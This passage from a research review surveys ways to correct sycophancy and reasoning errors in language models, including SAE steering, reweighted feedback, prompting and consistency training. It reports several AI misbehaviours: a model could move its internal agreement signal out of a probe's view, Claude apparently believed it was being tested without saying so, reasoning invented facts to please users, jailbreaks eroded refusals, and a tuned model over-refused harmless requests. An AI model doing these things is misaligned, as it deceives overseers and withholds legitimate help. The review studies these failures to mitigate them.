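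Dictionary size also affects what counts as a single feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstructed activations, which showed that the smaller dictionaries had been missing information. The researchers then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations because they reduce the number of active features. A small dictionary might represent a blue square with one feature for blue and another for square, while a large one can use a single feature for blue squares.

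There may therefore be no single sycophancy feature to switch off. One dictionary might have a feature for agreement in general, while another might have separate features for agreement on different subjects or in different tones. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

A feature may also respond to typical words instead of the reasoning they accompany. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) counts a feature as a reasoning feature only if it stays inactive on text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider". *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tested features by removing the verbal cues from passages while keeping the reasoning. For backtracking, where a writer abandons one line of thought for another, SAEs that process one token at a time recognised fewer than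 5 percent of the altered passages, while an SAE trained on longer chunks of text recognised 66 percent. Chunk-level features might therefore be better for finding errors that depend on how sentences relate to one another, though nobody seems to have used them to correct such errors.

### Controls for features and for whole dictionaries

Even an accurate label doesn't show what suppressing the feature will do. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predicted the effects of suppression from the model's weights and tested the predictions against matched controls. They chose features linked to a coherent group of words, such as "frozen", "ice" and "freezer", and paired each with a control feature that had no such group. The control came from the same layer, was active at the same position and had an equally large effect on the activations. Ablating the chosen feature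 changed the score of its main word more than ablating the control did in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

A matched feature is a stricter control than a random direction because the model uses that feature at that point in the text. The result shows that some SAE features have specific effects, but only on the next word. Researchers could use the same kind of control to test whether a feature affects an error.

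Controls can also show where side effects come from. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering the small model Phi-3 Mini towards refusing requests lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. Steering an unrelated feature as a control lowered overall performance by a similar amount, so much of the damage probably came from changing the model's activations at all, whichever feature was steered.

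Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to whole dictionaries. They trained SAEs in which some components stayed at, or close to, their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for making targeted edits to a model, compared with 0.72. Good scores on these tests therefore can't confirm that an SAE has found the model's own features. The result doesn't show that ordinary SAE features are random, because in one version directions could still move until their cosine similarity to the starting direction fell to 0.8, which leaves considerable room for learning.

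In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for 71 percent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. If real models are similar, an SAE could reconstruct activations well and still have no feature for a rare error.

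### Steering compared with simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared many ways of detecting a concept in a model's activations and of making the model write about it. They used 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

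3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives average results for some of the methods. Detection is measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LoRA is the economical form of fine-tuning that Itzhak and colleagues used.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
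| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by their detection scores greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. So high probe accuracy, such as the 99 percent in CogBias, is little reason to expect that steering along the same direction will work. It may not even show that the probe detects the concept, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection.

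AxBench is an imperfect guide to correcting errors. It measures whether a model can include a topic in an answer, whereas a correction has to remove a habit without changing the topic. Prompting also has an advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

#### Choosing better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which change what it writes. One early-layer feature responded strongly to the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no useful effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". Steering with a later-layer feature for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few features did both well.

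Arad and colleagues looked for output features by strengthening each feature once while the model read the neutral words "In my experience," and measuring how much more likely the feature's associated words became. In Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features that scored high on this measure raised the AxBench steering score from the original study's 0.191 to 0.546 at one layer, and from 0.140 to 0.470 at another. LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 at these layers, and prompting scored above 1.07 at both.

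Better selection explains only part of this improvement. Arad and colleagues' own steering scored 0.293 and 0.387 even without filtering, so about three quarters of the gain at the second layer came from other differences in method. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts that were hardest to steer, because they cover only the features that passed the filter.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and steered nearly as well as LoRA on several of the site's forums. When they dropped Arad and colleagues' output score from their own method, the results changed only modestly, so good labels may matter as much as measured effects. Prompting still did better, and Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" that is more useful for research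 than in products.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests including related features into which a concept has split, after finding that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best choice. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the similarity between a feature's direction and those of its neighbours partly predicts how strongly the feature must be steered. In Qwen3 8B, this similarity predicted only whether a feature would respond at all.

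These methods are harder to apply to reasoning errors. A hair feature should make words about hair more likely, but belief bias isn't tied to particular words. A feature that makes "valid" more likely might only make the model label more arguments valid. A better selection test would measure whether changing the feature corrects the model's answers where logic and believability conflict, without introducing errors where they agree. Researchers would need to run this test on different arguments from those in the final evaluation.

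### Side effects on related behaviour

*Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, October 2024) was an early systematic test of the side effects of steering. It covered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. For all 29, the model's general knowledge held up reasonably well at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but declined sharply beyond that range.

Within the range, the features did not always have the effects their labels suggested. Raising a feature for gender bias awareness increased the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent. Changing a feature for opposition to abortion shifted the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while changing a feature specifically about immigration shifted it by only 3.9 percent. Testing only the intended behaviour would have missed the effects on age bias and anti-immigration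 answers.

Changing either of two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine categories. The multiple-perspectives feature reduced the age bias score by 17 percent and the overall score by about 3 percent, without lowering accuracy. Anthropic considered this promising. But the scores came from multiple-choice questions, and a change that made the model less willing to commit to an answer could also lower them. Testing the model in open-ended conversation would show whether it had become fairer or just more evasive.

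*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a later paper on social bias, compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in the fine-tuned ones. An overall score did not show this difference. The assistants that people use are fine-tuned, so a correction that works before fine-tuning needs another test afterwards.

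#### Steering only when it is needed

One way to protect correct behaviour is to make the change depend on the input. Anthropic suggested conditional steering, which changes one feature only when another is active, but did not test it. Valentino and colleagues' K-CAST and Maraia and colleagues' Abstractors adapt the change to each argument, and on syllogisms both did better than the unmodified model.

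The benefit of steering depends on how common the error is and how well the system detects it. Suppose users state 1,000 beliefs, of which 100 are false, and a detector flags 90 percent of the false ones and 10 percent of the true ones. The system then steers the model away from agreement in 90 cases where the user is wrong and 90 where the user is right. This is much better than steering in every case, which would affect all 900 users who are right, but half of the interventions still affect such users. If the error is rarer than in this example, even a fairly accurate detector can lead the system to intervene mostly where the model's behaviour was already correct.

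### Longer answers and new settings

Most of this evidence comes from short answers. AxBench limited each answer to 128 tokens, and Arad and colleagues' first steering tests limited them to 20, about one sentence. An itinerary for a day in Canberra could run to 500 tokens. Steering usually acts on every token, so small distortions might accumulate over a long answer. Each new token also depends on the earlier ones, so one agreeable sentence might make later agreement more likely, despite the steering.

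*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) found that behaviour suppressed by an SAE intervention can often return while the intervention is still active.

Side effects can also appear only in a new setting. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied steering that makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five methods on four models with up to eight billion parameters, and included in each method a way to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

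This mostly worked on ordinary harmful requests, where safety scores changed by between −10 and +5 points. But when the same requests were put inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, safety fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model. In Llama 8B, difference-of-means steering lowered safety by only 4 points on the ordinary requests but by 28 on the jailbreaks.

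Corrections for sycophancy need a similar test, because a steered model might still agree that the Earth is round when a user says so calmly, but contradict a user who says it rudely or repeatedly. None of the methods in Goyal and Daumé's study used SAEs, so the problem isn't limited to features from a learned dictionary.

### When the feature becomes a reward

Training against a feature can make the model correct the user, or it can move the signal for agreement off the measured direction. In the three-number example from the start, activations measure 6.4 along the sycophancy direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) when the model agrees with the user and 1.4 when it corrects them. If training moved the signal to the second number, an activation such as (1, 6, 1) would also measure 1.4, because the direction gives that number zero weight. Later layers could learn to use that number, and the model would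 still write the itinerary for Sydney.

To tell these outcomes apart, researchers could use a judge without access to the activations to count the false claims that the trained model endorses. They could also train a new probe on the trained model. If the new probe easily detects agreement where the old one detects almost none, training has probably moved the feature.

A third possibility is that a higher reward changes behaviour without improving it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports an experiment that used SAE features of Octo-Base, a model that generates robot movements, to score possible next actions. The features reflected the task and its stages, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. Choosing the actions with the best feature scores raised the SAE reward well above what random choices achieved. But the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, no more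 than when it chose actions at random or scored them with random features. The original model, without this selection, succeeded in all four.

The result transfers to language models only in part. It shows that a feature can accompany success without being a good target for optimisation, and the same could happen with features for honesty or careful reasoning. The experiment did not test for hiding, because it only chose between actions and did not train the model. Four episodes are also too few to estimate how often such a reward fails, and controlling a robot differs from answering questions in many ways.

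*Features as Rewards* and Papadatos and Freedman's penalty both read the feature from a frozen model, so the trained model can't hide it by changing its own activations. In the numerical example, moving the signal of agreement to the second number would not increase the trained model's reward, because the frozen copy computes its own activations from the text. The trained model could still produce wording that misleads the probe, so developers need to keep checking the answers by other means.

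### What developers now expect from internal features

Interpretability teams at two large laboratories have become less confident that they can explain a whole model through its features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems by December 2025. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks in full, which has proved difficult, and it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

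Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The company runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Lindsey says such monitors are increasingly needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. In checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped find cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

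A tool like this reads activations without changing them, but it could help a developer choose a correction. For example, it could show whether a model that plans a visit to parliament in Sydney still represents Canberra as Australia's capital. The tool's description could be wrong, so the developer would still need to test the change against controls and on cases where the user is right.

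## Correcting the feedback, the prompt or the reasoning instead

Developers can try to correct a reasoning error by fixing the raters' comparisons, replacing the raters, rewording the prompt, having the model reason before it answers, or training it on better answers. These remedies are simpler than changing a feature, which requires access to the model's activations. Developers also have to test a feature change against controls and on answers that were already right. That work is worth doing only if the simpler remedies don't fully correct the error.

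### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

The Bradley–Terry formula treats all comparisons as equally reliable. A common extension adds a rationality parameter b:

P(A beats B) = σ(b · (r(A) − r(B)))

When b is large, raters almost always choose the answer with the higher reward, and when b is zero, they choose at random. (Papers usually call this parameter β, but it has nothing to do with the β in the KL penalty.) Developers normally fix it at 1. Horter and colleagues instead calculate it for each comparison:

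b = σ(k · (θ − D))

D is the estimated probability that a bias influenced the rater's choice, θ is the value of D at which b falls to one half, and k sets how steeply b falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so b is about 0.95 when D is 0.3 and about 0.05 when D is 0.5.

A comparison with a low b has little influence on the reward model, because under the formula the choice is nearly random whatever the scores are. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and a fourth chooses the correct one. If b is 1 for all four choices, the best-fitting reward model gives the biased answer a score log 3 (about 1.1) higher than the correct one. If b is 0.05 for the three biased choices and 0.95 for the correct one, the correct answer scores about 2.5 higher.

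A language model estimates D from the question, the two answers and the rater's choice. Because the estimate depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, a rater who avoids a tempting mistake keeps full weight. In a small test with 21 questions, training with estimates based only on the question led to 9.4 percent correct answers, no better than ordinary training, while estimates based only on the chosen answer led to 54.6 percent.

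The main experiment used questions on 29 reasoning errors from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, and paired a correct answer with a biased one. Instead of using human raters, the researchers simulated biased raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of comparisons. They then trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train Mistral 7B, which had answered 42.4 percent of the questions correctly before training.

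| Biased comparisons | Correct answers with b fixed at 1 (%) | Correct answers with b adjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

Ordinary training turned a three-to-one preference for biased answers into near certainty, much as a loose KL penalty did in the Sydney example. The adjusted version did better than even the untrained model, and its TruthfulQA score hardly changed.

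The judge was a small Mistral model. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each error to reverse its verdicts on errors where it was consistently wrong. After that, it picked out the more biased answer in 82 percent of validation pairs. Adjusting b raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points on the 21 errors where the judge was more than 85 percent accurate, but by at most one point on the four where it was close to guessing. The method therefore depends on the judge already being able to recognise the error. Training directly on the judge's choices might work just as well, but Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of b.

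Real comparisons would also be harder to judge, because few pair a known error with a known correct answer. The method depends on a good detector, as does the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived.

### Working out what the rater believed

Giving a suspect choice less weight discards most of the information in it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting the choice in light of the rater's beliefs. A rater who prefers the itinerary for Sydney may want an accurate answer but think that Sydney is Australia's capital, in which case they would want the model to correct the user. Another rater may know that Sydney isn't the capital and choose the same itinerary because they like its warmer tone.

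In this theory, a person values an answer by adding up its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The rater's score depends on the features the rater believes are present, while the answer's true value depends on the features it actually has. Suppose, for example, that a rater misses a security hole in a working program and gives the program 1 point. Ordinary training teaches the model that such programs are worth 1 point. A developer who knows what the rater noticed can instead attribute the point to the program working. If the same rater spots a hole in another working program and scores it −2, the hole must lower the score by 3 points, so the first program's true value is also −2.

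This fails if the rater never notices a security hole in any program. The scores are then consistent with the rater placing any value on security holes, even a positive one, and a model trained on those scores could learn to write insecure code.

Nobody can list everything a rater believes, so Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's activations as a substitute. One version of the model would imitate the rater's limited understanding, perhaps because it was prompted to or came from an earlier point in training. Developers would train a linear probe to predict the rater's scores from that version's activations, then apply the same probe to a more capable version, whose activations might represent the hole that the rater missed. The paper contains no experiments, and they call the imitation step the most speculative part. A prompt to think like a typical rater could change what a model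 writes without changing its internal representation of the program.

### Replacing the rater

AI raters don't get tired or rush, and they have no stake in a prompt that somebody else wrote, but they make errors of their own. In CogBias, models' choices between two answers often depended on which came first. Horter and colleagues showed their small judge each pair in both orders to reduce this effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models also differ from people in how they judge long and vague answers. An AI rater built from the same pretrained model as the policy may share the policy's errors, and its ratings would then reinforce them.

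Some developers have an AI grade answers against written principles, such as a constitution or a model specification. The principles can name an error that raters tend to overlook, and developers can read and revise them. But they cover only what their writers anticipated, and Lambert notes that sycophancy tends to be missing from such criteria. Their emphasis also matters. In work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, rubrics that stressed empathy and social harmony increased inappropriate agreement.

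Where a program can verify the answer, checkable rewards remove the influence of raters' preference for polish and confidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, their models misled people far less. But a weak check brings back a similar problem. The programs that fooled their student raters came from models trained on two simple tests. Training with checkable rewards can also worsen other errors. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, it made models more overconfident, and OLMo 3 became more likely to share users' opinions during this stage.

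### Having the model reason first

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to try, but its effect depends on the error. A request for factual accuracy greatly reduced sycophancy in Claude Fable 5.1, while corrective instructions in CogBias left most judgment errors unchanged. Asking Qwen2.5 32B to reason step by step reduced its belief bias about as much as steering did, and raised its accuracy much more.

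Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested whether reasoning also reduces sycophancy. They gave six models about 6,000 multiple-choice questions, half factual and half on matters of opinion or judgment. Each question came in three versions: with no suggested answer, with one from the user, and with one from "a Stanford professor". They counted an answer as sycophantic if the model switched from its original choice to the suggested one. The table covers factual questions that the model originally answered correctly.

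| Sycophantic answers (%), direct → with reasoning | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3 → 8.2 | 83.9 → 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 → 25.1 | 50.7 → 18.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 → 14.5 | 50.4 → 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 → 23.9 | 77.3 → 44.2 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 → 1.3 | 21.8 → 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 → 17.2 | 16.0 → 25.1 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse. On matters of opinion, its effect depended on who made the suggestion. When a professor made it, reasoning removed sycophancy in 4,229 cases across all six models and introduced it in 551. When the user made it, reasoning removed sycophancy in 1,705 cases and introduced it in 1,834. Claude accounted for 615 of the new cases and only 7 of the corrected ones.

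Lower sycophancy doesn't always mean better answers, either. With reasoning, Llama switched to a third option, neither its original choice nor the suggested one, in 31 to 37 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 5 percent without it. Feng and colleagues regard this as independent thinking, but if the original answer to a factual question was right, the third option is also wrong.

#### Sycophancy disguised as argument

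When a model reasoned its way to the suggested answer, its reasoning made the answer look better supported than it was. On factual questions, the reasoning most often favoured a different option, or none, before switching abruptly to the suggested one. Less often, it contained a miscalculation or an invented fact that led to the suggested answer. On matters of opinion, it usually gave only the advantages of the suggested choice. This reasoning hardly differed in length, sentence structure or tone from what the models wrote when nobody had suggested an answer, so a hurried rater would see little sign of a problem.

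The successful cases were no easier to recognise, because most of the reasoning that avoided the suggested answer never mentioned the suggestion. Feng and colleagues also used the three open models' activations to track which answer each model favoured at ten points in its reasoning. When reasoning introduced sycophancy, the activations favoured the original answer at first, then shifted towards the suggested one. A probe applied only to the prompt could miss these cases.

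Steering can also fail to remove less obvious forms of sycophancy. In *Beacon* (2025), steering Qwen2.5 7B raised accuracy on a small sycophancy test from 66.7 to 75.8 percent. But the share of remaining failures that involved hedged agreement rose from 26.7 to 63.6 percent, as openly emotional agreement became less common.

### Letting AI agents search for remedies

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, hallucination and concealing uncertainty. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents trained open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, spent about half an hour on each attempt, and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

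The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result a method closed. For example, a method that raises a model from 40 to 55 percent closes a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these scores over several benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56 percent relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers and 28 percent on preference methods such as DPO. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, while 95 percent of those for power seeking used preference methods. Partway through their work on correcting concealed uncertainty, the agents switched to preference methods because these scored better. About a quarter of all methods added activation steering to the main training.

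For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues had collected ideas from 28 human researchers for seven of the failures, and the agents' top method beat the best of those ideas on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the highest of roughly 150 attempts.

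#### What the improvements cost

This made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Their scores fell on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The researchers rejected methods that damaged general ability, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

A model could also score higher on safety by refusing more requests. In a separate run on a model with 32 billion parameters, an AI judge graded conversations for ten failures at once. The version with the highest safety score closed 64.5 percent of the gap on sycophancy and delusion, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests too often. The best version they accepted closed 16.7 percent.

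#### Which part of the method mattered

For sycophancy in Qwen3.5 2B, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with some kinds of method ruled out.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data as it stood | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5 |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7 |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4 |

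Self-distillation trains a model to match the probability that a frozen copy of itself gives to each possible answer. For example, the copy can read the question without the user's opinion while the model in training reads it with the opinion. Adding this technique helped far more than the freedom to build new data.

Data may matter more in larger models. In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 could change only the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached a combined alignment score of 65 percent on the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. It had already learned from some alignment data before the experiment.

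### Training on outputs or on activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between an internal and an external remedy for sycophancy. The researchers paired a plain question with a version in which the user also favoured a wrong answer. The external method trained the model to answer the second prompt as it had answered the first. The internal method trained it to have the same activations on the second prompt as on the first, by penalising the squared distance between them over the words that both prompts shared at the end.

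Before any training, the researchers copied the activations from the plain prompt into the model as it read the prompt containing the user's opinion. Gemma 2 2B then avoided sycophancy 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. Copying the activations at a single layer raised the rate to only 65 percent, which suggests that a user's opinion influences the answer by several routes.

In four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two training methods reduced sycophancy about equally. The internal method tended to reduce it slightly more, while the external method improved accuracy on exam questions more and worked better against jailbreaks. DPO on the same pairs was extremely effective in the smallest model but did worst of all in Gemini.

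In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained on two narrower internal targets: the activity inside each layer's MLP block and the pattern of attention between words. Training on either reduced sycophancy substantially more than training on outputs did. Training on attention also protected best against jailbreaks, though not clearly better than Irpan and colleagues' internal method. Output training worked better on some other problems. For example, Gemma 3 27B produces increasingly distressed text when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Output training almost eliminated this, but all three internal methods made it worse.

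Both approaches use the model's answer to the plain question as the standard, so they don't correct that answer when it is wrong. Gautam and colleagues cite evidence that consistency training can reinforce misbehaviour a model already has. Training a model to ignore wrong suggestions could also teach it to ignore correct ones. The main test by Irpan and colleagues didn't check for this, because it used only wrong suggestions.

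One of the agents' methods for deception addresses this by training the model on pairs of texts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. The model learns to correct a text that says Australia's capital is Sydney and to continue one that says it is Canberra, so a habit of contradicting everything would not help.

#### Learning from a steered copy

The best method for reducing sycophancy in Chen and colleagues' unrestricted search combined feature-level and ordinary training. It steered a copy of the model away from the sycophancy direction, then trained the original to match the copy's output probabilities. The trained model needs no steering when it runs, which avoids a weakness of many feature-level corrections. About three quarters of the methods in that search used steering, typically to create a training target in this way.

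On a test of personal advice, the best method that used self-distillation without steering closed 12.9 percent of the gap, while the method with steering closed 33.3 percent. Steering brought a smaller increase on a test of feedback that users ask for, from 61.9 to 67.7 percent. The overall scores imply that both methods closed about 8 percent of the gap on the third benchmark, which consists of factual questions where the user suggests an answer. Steering therefore seems to have helped with social sycophancy much more than with false agreement.

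The evidence for this combination is still limited. Each search ran once, and the unrestricted one also allowed preference methods and reinforcement learning, so steering may not explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues compared the searches only on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. Training on a copy steered in a random direction would show how much of the gain came from the sycophancy direction itself.
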